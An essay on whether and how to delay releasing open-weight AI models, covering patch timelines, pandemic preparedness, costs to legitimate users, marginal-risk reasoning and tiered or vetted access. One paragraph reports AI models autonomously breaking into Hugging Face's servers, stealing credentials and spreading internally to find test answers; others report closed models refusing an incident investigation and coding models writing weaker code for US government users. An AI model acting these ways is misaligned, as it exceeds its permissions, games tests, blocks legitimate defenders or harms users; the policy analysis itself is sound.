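| Date in 2026 | Findings of all severities | Marked as fixed |
|---|---|---|
| 8 September | 26,153 | 202 |
| 2 November | 37,966 | 217 |

Z.ai published GLM-5.3's weights in August, four to five months after Glasswing began. By the September count, an open-weight model could already build complete exploits, while Anthropic's record showed fewer than 1% of the findings as fixed. That figure understates the progress, because the record covers the open-source scan and probably misses most repairs that partners made to their own products. Anthropic also rarely updates the record, and VulnCheck itself traced 442 published vulnerabilities to Anthropic. Many other findings were minor, unconfirmed or wrong.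 Poireault (2026) reports in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* that the maintainer of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, examined 34 of Anthropic's reports and rejected 19.

Even allowing for all this, checking and repair were clearly the bottleneck. Poireault quotes an October statement in which Anthropic said it had manually reviewed only about 6,000 of more than 29,000 candidates. Waiting is risky because other people independently find the same flaws, and although researchers will usually report them, attackers will not. By November, Anthropic had marked about 1,670 findings as duplicates, up from two in September.

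A patch protects users only after they install it. Cybernews' *Attackers exploit just 0.5% of disclosed vulnerabilities* gives Microsoft's figures for different kinds of machines, and Infosecurity Magazine's *Exploited Flaws Typically Take Three Months to Patch, Moody’s Finds* gives medians from the credit-rating company Moody's.

| Step | Time |
|---|---|
| Writing a patch for a serious flaw found by Mythos Preview | Two weeks on average |
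| Patching Windows workstations | About two weeks |
| Patching Windows servers | More than a month |
| Patching Linux servers | Can exceed ten weeks |
| Patching network appliances | Can exceed a year |
| Patching flaws that attackers are known to exploit, all systems | 87 days |
| Patching other flaws, all systems | 107 days |

Two weeks to write a patch and 107 days to install it add up to about four months, the lower end of AISI's estimated lag. Defenders could therefore fix about half of the flaws in that time, but only if maintainers learned of them on the first day. The Moody's figures use data from February 2026, before Mythos Preview, so defenders may have become faster. Help Net Security's *AI shrinks vulnerability exploitation window to hours* (2026) reports that the average time to fix a flaw among customers of the security company Synack fell from 63 days in 2024 to 38 in 2025.

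Publishing a patch also helps attackers, as GLM-5.3's attacks on Firefox showed. In SC Media's *In the AI era, the pre-patch window needs its own security playbook*, a security practitioner describes how a team used Claude Code to study a patch for Drupal, a system for running websites. With some help from a human researcher, the team had a working attack 51 minutes after the patch appeared. Real attackers are slower, but the security company Rapid7 found an average of only three days between the disclosure of a serious flaw and its first use in an attack, according to Help Net Security's *71% of vulnerability exploitation starts within a week of disclosure* (2026).

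That average covers only flaws that attackers have used. Microsoft counts only about 2,000 of these among the nearly 383,000 flaws disclosed since 1999. Rapid7 reports that AI has led to an explosion in the discovery of flaws but not in their exploitation. But its data end in September, when GLM-5.3 had been public for only a few weeks, so they are weak evidence of what attackers will do with such models.

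Attackers exploit so few flaws that defenders do not have to clear the whole backlog. They can begin with systems that anyone can reach from the internet, and block access to a vulnerable feature while they test the permanent fix. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) responded to the Zero Energy result by advising organisations to take unnecessary services off the internet, retire systems they cannot patch, protect administrators' accounts and practise recovering from an attack. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* notes that the NCSC also wants organisations to deal with vulnerabilities within hours. Judging by the medians above, few will manage that soon. But an organisation could follow much of the other advice within a few months, which would offer some protection even against undiscovered flaws.

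### Countermeasures against a pandemic

In biology, the main countermeasure, vaccines, takes longer than the lag. Scientists published the genome of the COVID-19 virus in January 2020, and the United Kingdom authorised the first fully tested vaccine in December, almost 11 months later. By the end of 2021, more than half of the world's population had received at least one dose, but fewer than one in ten people in low-income countries had. Even this pace was exceptionally fast, because researchers had already studied related coronaviruses for years, and under Operation Warp Speed the US government paid companies to start manufacturing before their trials had finished.

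A preparation window of four to seven months would be too short for such a programme even if defenders knew which virus to expect, which they wouldn't. The window opens when a model shows that it could help someone make a dangerous virus, but vaccine developers can't start until they have a particular virus to work on, which may be after people have begun to fall ill. Faster development would help. CEPI, an international coalition, aims to have a vaccine ready within 100 days of identifying a new threat, but people would still have to manufacture and distribute it.

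Defenders could use the extra time for measures that work against many viruses. Toner suggests screening orders for synthetic DNA, stockpiling protective equipment, expanding disease monitoring and building spare capacity to make vaccines. She also lists a universal flu vaccine, which researchers have pursued for decades. A government could buy masks within months and store them for years, but no plausible delay in releasing a model would guarantee a universal vaccine.

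It is also unclear when the window in biology opened. In 2025, Toner thought it had already opened for known viruses, because OpenAI had said its models were "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats. If she was right, governments have had well over a year, which is enough time to build stockpiles and write screening rules. There is much less evidence on how far open-weight models trail closed ones in biology than in cybersecurity, so nobody can say with confidence how much time remains.

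### Does broad access favour defenders?

Delay also hurts defenders outside the chosen group. NVIDIA's July 2026 industry letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, argues that if attackers use advanced AI, defenders need models of comparable ability to detect, simulate and respond to attacks, and that open models let many teams find and repair flaws. Dario Amodei replied in Anthropic's statement that broad access is at least as likely to favour attackers as defenders. In biology, for example, he fears that attackers could move quickly, whereas defence is "a multi-year operational task in the best case". The history of COVID-19 vaccines supports his point about defence, but the speed of attackers is still a prediction.

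Supporters of the letter can point to what happened at Hugging Face that same month. An autonomous AI system used a malicious dataset to run code on the company's servers, stole login details and spread through several internal systems over a weekend. OpenAI later disclosed that the attackers were its own models, which had been looking for the answers to a test they were taking. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that staff first tried to analyse more than 17,000 recorded actions with closed models. These refused because the material contained real attack commands and their safeguards could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. The staff then ran the open-weight model GLM-5.2 on the company's own hardware, which let them finish in hours what would normally have taken days without sending the stolen login details outside the company.

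The Hugging Face incident is good evidence that safeguards on closed models can stop legitimate defenders from using them when they most need them. It does not support the letter's claim that defenders need models comparable to the attacker's. GLM-5.2 was far behind the leading closed models at building exploits, but it was good enough to reconstruct the attack. Hugging Face would still have had a useful open model under a policy that delayed open models by a few months.

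Vetted access might also have solved the problem. OpenAI admitted Hugging Face to its programme for trusted defenders after the attack, according to Open Source For You (2026), and Anthropic runs a similar scheme for security professionals. But a company has to join before it needs help, and it would still send sensitive data to an outside provider. Hugging Face recommends keeping a capable model ready on private hardware, but says its experience is not an argument against safeguards on hosted models. One incident also can't show whether open release helps defenders overall, because it doesn't show how many attackers would use the same weights.

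Glasswing suggests that the answer in cybersecurity depends on who can repair the software. In three weeks, business customers used Claude Opus 4.7, a model on general sale, to patch more than 2,100 flaws. Anthropic says they were this fast largely because they were fixing their own code. Companies like these benefit from wider access to capable models. A volunteer maintainer with hundreds of unread reports gains little from another model that can find flaws, and an attacker needs only one unrepaired flaw.

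### Time that nobody uses

The value of a longer delay depends on how fast defenders work. The security company Detectify measured what share of serious flaws its customers fixed within 90 days of detection, as Help Net Security's *Most open critical and high flaws are over 90 days old* (2026) reports. If r is that share and the customers keep working at the same rate, the share still open after t days is

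(1 − r)^(t/90)

The table applies this to the two ends of AISI's estimated lag.

| Sector | Fixed within 90 days | Still open after four months | Still open after seven months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consumer brands | 46.2% | 43% | 23% |
| Technology | 37.4% | 53% | 33% |
| Finance | 30.6% | 61% | 42% |
| Manufacturing | 23.9% | 69% | 52% |
| Public sector | 8.3% | 89% | 81% |

Three extra months would let the consumer brands close another fifth of their serious flaws, but public bodies would close only about 7%. The real difference may be larger, because organisations tend to fix the easy flaws first and leave the difficult ones. Some of the unfixed flaws are on unimportant systems, where leaving them may be reasonable.

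Detectify had already told its public-sector customers about the flaws, so lack of warning does not explain their result. The company's chief executive blames old equipment, slow procurement, a shortage of specialists and systems that belong to another department. Releasing an open-weight model later would change none of this. Public bodies would need money to replace old systems and someone with the authority to switch them off. Without these, they would be almost as exposed after seven months as after four.

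## What does friction cost, and for which capabilities is it worth it?

A delay hurts people who would have used the model for legitimate work, whether or not defenders make use of the extra time. How much they lose depends on what they wanted the weights for and whether they can get the same thing another way.

### Lower prices and more competition

Price is the main attraction of open-weight models for many companies. *China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War* (Uren, 2026) summarises a November 2026 report on American companies' use of Chinese models by Republicans on the US House homeland security committee and the House select committee on China. For companies that pay for access over the internet, American models can cost up to 30 times as much per token as Chinese ones. The report gives no estimate of the cost of running a model on private hardware, so the saving for companies that do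 this is less clear. Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the programming tool Cursor, said they choose models for performance, cost, speed and flexibility. Anysphere used Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 as the base for its own coding model.

Open weights lower prices because the developer is not the only seller. *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models*, published by the Manhattan Institute, a New York think tank, explains that any company with servers can offer a published model, so competition pushes the price towards the cost of the computing. Customers benefit even if they never download the model themselves. But the paper also attributes part of China's success to state subsidies, so some of the saving could disappear if the subsidies ended, even if the models stayed open.

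If a government restricted open models, start-ups would probably suffer most, because they spend a lot on AI and have little bargaining power. Closed developers would gain customers. An August 2026 essay in Just Security argues that cheap Chinese models are displacing American developers of open models. A ban on Chinese models would give those developers more customers, but it could also take away models they build on. The Manhattan Institute notes that some of the largest American open releases of 2026 are built on Chinese models.

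### Private use

An open model lets an organisation keep sensitive data on its own hardware, as Hugging Face did when it investigated the attack on its servers. *Examining Anthropic's proposals for regulating open AI models*, by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, lists sensitive data analysis, regulated work and authorised security testing as professional uses for which open models remain important. Without open models, organisations doing this work would have to manage without a capable model or trust a provider with material they would rather keep private.

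A restriction's effect on privacy depends on whether it applies to a service or to the weights. In 2025, Germany's data protection authority found that DeepSeek's app unlawfully transferred users' data to China. As the Atlantic Council points out, an open model running on the user's own hardware does not send data anywhere. Blocking the app therefore protects users' privacy, but blocking the weights would remove the most private way to use the model.

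Keeping the data private does not make the model's output trustworthy. The Manhattan Institute cites a June 2026 test by the consulting firm Booz Allen, in which three of four Chinese coding models wrote more vulnerable code when told that the user worked for the US government. This does not prove that anyone intended the effect, and the institute says there is no public evidence that a state has planted a backdoor (a hidden instruction that makes a model misbehave in certain situations). But a buyer cannot rule one out by inspecting the weights. DoorDash told the House committees that it treats everything a model produces as untrusted, which is sensible with closed models too.

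### Safety research

Researchers need a model's weights, not just its answers, to study what happens inside it or to test whether its safeguards survive fine-tuning. Outsiders who had the weights showed that tamper-resistant safeguards were much weaker than their developers had reported.

But much of this work does not require the most capable model. *Deep Ignorance* tested data filtering on models of 6.9 billion parameters, hundreds of times smaller than Kimi K3. *Position* (Upadhyay, Bandi et al., 2025) proposes requiring large AI companies to release small "analog" models, trained like their biggest closed models and distilled from them. Outsiders could then check safety claims and study the models' inner workings without getting the full capability. The main limitation is that researchers cannot use a small model to study an ability that appears only in the large one. Developers may also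 object to giving rivals a distilled copy of their work.

A delay of a few months would hinder researchers much less than a permanent restriction, because they could keep studying older models. The delay would hinder them most when they wanted to examine a new kind of behaviour in a model before many people relied on it.

### Independence from foreign suppliers

Governments that want their own language models often start from someone else's open weights. Researchers at the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, compiled an index of 139 government-backed AI projects outside the United States and China. *Open Weights and Sovereign AI*, an article by one of them, counts 50 projects that involve language models. Of the 40 that disclose their method, 23 build at least partly on an open-weight model. If open weights were no longer available, those countries would have to pay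 for their own pre-training or buy access to a foreign service.

The June 2026 order that cut off Claude Fable 5 showed that users of a foreign service can lose access to it. The British government began to assess what losing American models would cost the country (Kahn, 2026, *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI.’*). The Japanese developer Sakana advertised its Fugu Ultra model as offering "frontier capability without the risk of export controls", according to an essay in Lawfare, and the city government of Rio de Janeiro published a model built on Alibaba's Qwen. These projects must have begun before the order, but they show that customers have alternatives when a supplier becomes unreliable.

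Building on Chinese weights creates a different dependence. Japan's government partly funded Rakuten AI 3.0, the country's largest model when it came out in March 2026. People who inspected its configuration files found it was built on DeepSeek V3, according to Homeland Security Newswire's *Open Models Are Becoming a Tool of Chinese Statecraft*. China cannot take that copy back, but it could stop its companies from publishing the next version. In July, The Wire China's *Can China Keep Its AI Open?* (2026) cited a Reuters report that China's commerce ministry had discussed with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai restricting foreign access to the most advanced models. The strictest option discussed was barring public release.

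The October export proposal made this concern more pressing. In CNAS's *A Closing Door on Open Weights?*, Chilukuri describes the proposal as a potential shift in Beijing's long support for open weights and considers what this could mean for countries that want control over their own AI. CNAS does not sell models, so it has no sales at stake. Chatham House judges that countries without frontier developers are significantly better off with foreign open models than with foreign closed ones, though they may still be dependent. That seems right, since a country with the weights can keep using an old model while it looks for another supplier.

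Restrictions by the United States alone could increase China's influence. Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026) warns that rules penalising open models would favour American companies with closed models at home but give up leadership in open models to other countries. China is most likely to gain influence where it has a model about as good as the American one that the rules keep off the market.

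### The July letter, Anthropic's reply and David Sacks

*Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, the industry letter of 24 July 2026, began with 25 signatories, including NVIDIA, Microsoft and Meta. Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, counted 235 by 2 August. The signatories argue that open weights reduce costs, let customers keep control of their data and prevent a few providers from becoming single points of failure. They acknowledge that developers lose control of released weights and cannot easily trace modified versions, but oppose a ban. They ask the US government to give start-ups and researchers more computing power, invest in shared datasets and testing tools, and avoid premature restrictions.

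Many of the signatories would profit from this. NVIDIA and Dell sell hardware for running models, Microsoft rents it out, and Hugging Face hosts the files. The French developer Mistral publishes open models. The investment firms Andreessen Horowitz and Y Combinator back start-ups that would pay more without cheap models. OpenAI's position is harder to explain by its commercial interests. Two days before the letter, Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) reported that OpenAI and Anthropic agreed on the need for more scrutiny of open models. Closed developers stand to benefit from such scrutiny, but OpenAI still signed the letter. Fortune's *Top AI companies say they want Chinese models to stay available* (2026) reports that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had told journalists that "having more models is a good thing" but did not directly say that he opposed a ban.

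Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026) calls Anthropic the most prominent company that did not sign the letter. In Anthropic's reply, Amodei nevertheless agrees with much of it, including that open weights widen access, give customers more control and strengthen competition for at least some uses. He calls open models without dangerous capabilities "a public good". But he disputes that openness necessarily makes safeguards easier to develop, and he doubts that broad access favours defenders. He thinks mandatory tests of every sufficiently capable model, open or closed, should settle such questions. Anthropic sells closed models, so it would gain if the tests kept a strong open competitor off the market.

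David Sacks, a venture capitalist who has advised President Trump on AI, objects to any agency that approves models before release. He calls it "a DMV for AI", after the state offices that license American drivers and are known for long queues. He predicts that models would wait for approval while China, which "will not adopt the same constraints", moved ahead. Sacks also accuses Amodei of regulatory capture, or using regulation to protect established companies from competitors. As a technology investor, Sacks has his own reasons to prefer light regulation.

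His worry about queues has some support. According to the Center for American Progress, OpenAI first released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of trusted partners at the government's request and waited for the administration to approve a broad launch in July. The arrangement was formally voluntary, but OpenAI had just seen the government cut off Fable 5. Sacks's prediction about China looks weaker since October, when Beijing proposed its own licensing system, but Beijing also promised automatic licences for open releases, so Chinese developers might wait very little.

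Amodei answers the accusation of regulatory capture by noting that Anthropic favours exemptions for small companies and less capable models. These would protect most start-ups and universities, but not a small company that trained a frontier model. Kahn adds that San Francisco has more than 3,000 restaurants despite plenty of regulation. The comparison is only partly reassuring. Opening a restaurant costs far less than training a frontier model, so the restaurant market has many more competitors and an extra fixed expense matters less there.

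Sacks says that frontier AI is "too powerful to centralize", while Amodei thinks open models solve only part of the problem because people still need a lot of computing power to train and run them. Both points are valid. Published weights stop a single company from deciding who may use a finished model and at what price, but they don't give users the means to train the next one.

### The risk that a release adds

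Withholding an open model may prevent less harm than people could do with it, because they might do the same harm with something else. R Street Institute's *Model Panic* recommends asking whether restricting one provider controls a capability or merely determines who can use it easily. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) had already proposed a systematic way to answer this, a six-step framework for assessing marginal risk. GLM-5.3's attacks on Firefox can illustrate the steps.

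1. **Identify the threat.** An attacker could turn published security fixes into working attacks before users install the updates.
2. **Establish the existing risk.** Skilled people could already do this without an open model.
3. **Establish the existing defences.** Browser makers distribute updates, and companies watch their networks for intruders.
4. **Look for evidence of added risk.** GLM-5.3 produced working attacks for about $1,000 each. Investigators would have to compare this with the cost of using earlier open models, closed models or human experts.
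5. **Consider how easily people can defend against the new risk.** Mozilla could shorten the time between publishing a fix and delivering it to users.
6. **State the uncertainties and assumptions.** For example, nobody knows how many criminals would use the model this way.

Judging each model by how much harm its release would add keeps officials from treating every bad use of the model as a consequence of its release. But it can also make a long series of releases look harmless. Suppose a government permits any model that adds no more than 10% to the expected harm from models already public. Ten releases that each add 10% would all comply, but together they would raise the expected harm to about 2.6 times its starting level (1.1¹⁰). After 20 such releases, it would be about 6.7 times as high as at the start.

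A government could prevent this by comparing each new model with those available on a fixed date, or by setting an absolute limit. Either rule works best if it applies to all leading developers. If one of them has already published a model above the limit, withholding a similar model will not undo the harm, so officials need to know both the total risk and how much of it they can still prevent.

### An illustrative calculation

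A simple formula can show when a delay is worth its cost:

net value = T × (s × H − B)

T is the delay in months, and H is the expected harm per month if anyone can download the model. s is the share of that harm the delay prevents, and B is the monthly value of the benefits users lose.

The amounts in this example are invented. Suppose a developer withholds a model with strong hacking skills for six months. Publishing it would cause $300 million of expected harm per month. The delay would prevent 80% of that harm, but users would lose benefits worth $150 million per month. The delay's net value would be 6 × (0.8 × 300 − 150), or $540 million. It would break even if it prevented half of the harm.

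Now suppose an equally capable model is already available for download. Attackers can use that one, so the delay prevents only 5% of the harm. Legitimate users can switch to it too, which reduces their loss to perhaps a fifth, or $30 million per month. The remaining loss includes the value of having another supplier. The result is 6 × (0.05 × 300 − 30), a net loss of $90 million.

The table repeats both calculations for biology and ordinary programming. In the biology case, the developer publishes the model but removes its specialised knowledge of dangerous viruses, so few users lose anything. The harm of $100 million per month comes from a one in 100,000 chance each month of a $10 trillion pandemic.

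| What the developer withholds for six months | Expected harm per month | Benefits lost per month | Net value if no equal model is public | Net value if an equal model is public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specialised virology knowledge | $100 million | $5 million | +$450 million | +$24 million |
| A model with strong hacking skills | $300 million | $150 million | +$540 million | −$90 million |
| A programming model with weak hacking skills | $10 million | $150 million | −$852 million | −$177 million |

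The biology result depends on a probability that nobody has measured. If the monthly chance of a pandemic were one in ten million, the harm would be $1 million per month, and withholding the knowledge would lose about $25 million even if no equal model were available. Expected harm also treats a small chance of a catastrophe as equal to a certain but moderate loss, though many people would pay extra to avoid the catastrophe.

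The formula counts only what happens during the delay. If defenders used the six months to reduce the harm from hacking by a tenth over the following year, the delay would be worth $360 million more. The formula also adds together gains and losses that fall on different organisations, such as a hospital that avoids an attack and a start-up that pays more for its software.

Developers rarely know how long they will remain ahead. If a rival published an equal model after one month, the six-month delay in the hacking example would gain $90 million in the first month and lose $15 million in each of the next five, for a net gain of only $15 million. Ending the delay as soon as the rival's model appeared would preserve the full $90 million. A rule on delayed release should therefore allow the delay to end early.

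### Tiers, schedules and vetted access

Özcan and colleagues propose tiered release, in which the results of a risk assessment determine how open a model may be. Thinking Machines, an American AI developer, has suggested moving in stages from a monitored service to full release, according to SmarterX's *Washington Is Close to Vetting AI Models Before Release*. China may be moving in a similar direction. In *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models*, Cheung and Wang (2026) expect the government to let developers publish basic models freely, to review frontier models and to keep the most sensitive ones in the country. All these systems depend on good tests, because nobody can recall a dangerous model once it has been approved and published.

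The Manhattan Institute proposes giving American developers the antitrust exemption they want so that they can cooperate against security threats and distillation. In exchange, they would have to publish capable open-weight models at predictable intervals, after independent risk evaluations. Businesses could then plan around American models instead of depending on Chinese ones.

The interval would be hard to set. If open-weight models trail the closed frontier by about four months, an American model published a year after its closed counterpart would attract few users. One published after two months would attract many, but it would also advance the open frontier and give defenders less time to prepare. Publishing at about the same time as comparable Chinese models would add little risk and give users another supplier. The institute accepts that the range of suitable models may be narrow.

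Under vetted access, only approved researchers or defenders may use a capability. In 2024 the US telecommunications agency NTIA recommended that the government help independent researchers get access to certain closed models. Approved users can work through a monitored service without holding the weights. Research that requires the weights is riskier because they can leak, as LLaMA's did. A secure facility where researchers can examine the weights but not copy them would reduce that risk, but the work would be slower and fewer researchers could take part.

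| Capability | Tiered release | Scheduled release | Vetted access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | Publish the model without the most dangerous knowledge | Poor fit, since the danger may outlast the delay | Good fit, since few laboratories need the knowledge |
| Cyber | Useful until an equal model is public | Useful if defenders repair software in the meantime | Useful, but misses many small organisations |
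| Ordinary programming | Publish | Delay costs more than it prevents | Unnecessary |
| Recipe without weights | Withhold only the parts specific to dangerous skills | Gains a few months at most | Hard to keep within the group |

### Biology

The case for friction is strongest in biology, because developers may be able to remove the dangerous knowledge without making the model worse for most users. Vaccine researchers would lose something, but there are few enough laboratories for a government or company to vet them. Setting a fixed date to release the removed knowledge makes less sense, since vaccines against an unknown virus will not be ready in six months. The developer should publish that knowledge only when tests or better defences justify it.

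Before anyone relies on withholding knowledge from a new model, testers would have to find out what existing open models can already do. SaferAI found that GLM-5.2 refused none of the biology tasks it was given. If those tasks covered the steps where real attackers get stuck, withholding the same knowledge from a new model would achieve little, and screening DNA orders would be a better use of money.

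### Cyber

In cybersecurity, developers cannot yet remove the dangerous skill without damaging ordinary programming, so delaying the skill's release usually means delaying the whole model. This also holds back legitimate users, so it is worthwhile only for abilities that open models do not yet have. By December 2026, anyone could download GLM-5.3 and use it to turn published browser fixes into attacks. Withholding another model because it can do the same would mostly inconvenience its legitimate users. But GLM-5.3 failed Hacktron's exploit test, which Claude Mythos 5.1 passed. Temporarily withholding the weights of an open model that could pass that test would still keep attackers from getting an ability that GLM-5.3 lacks.

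Vetted access can run during such a hold, so that large software companies can fix their products first. Small organisations would have to rely on those fixes, because few of them will apply for access or have staff who can use the model.

### Ordinary programming

The case for openness is strongest for everyday work such as routine programming, and the main parties hardly disagree about it. Amodei's proposal would exempt less capable models, and the letter's signatories want businesses to use cheap models for everyday tasks. A delay would raise the cost of legitimate work while attackers kept using the models they already have. The decision is harder when a programming model becomes good enough to pass the threshold for dangerous hacking. The developer might then publish a somewhat weaker version, which would preserve most of the benefit for companies that only need routine software.

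### A recipe without weights

Anyone using a published recipe still has to train the model, so the immediate risk comes mainly from states and well-funded companies. Testers cannot evaluate a recipe directly, but they can test the model the developer trained with it. If that model is dangerously good at hacking, the developer could publish the general training method and withhold the exploit exercises and scoring programs.

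Delaying the publication of general methods on a schedule would gain little, because rivals can work them out within months, as DeepSeek did after o1. Vetted access would have the same problem as the plan to share only parts of the bird flu papers, which is that too many people would need the details.

Secrecy would mostly hurt people outside the leading companies. Universities could not check how a model was made, and smaller developers would repeat experiments that others had already done. The largest developers would lose much less, because they have the staff and processors to rediscover a method, and each already knows its own methods.
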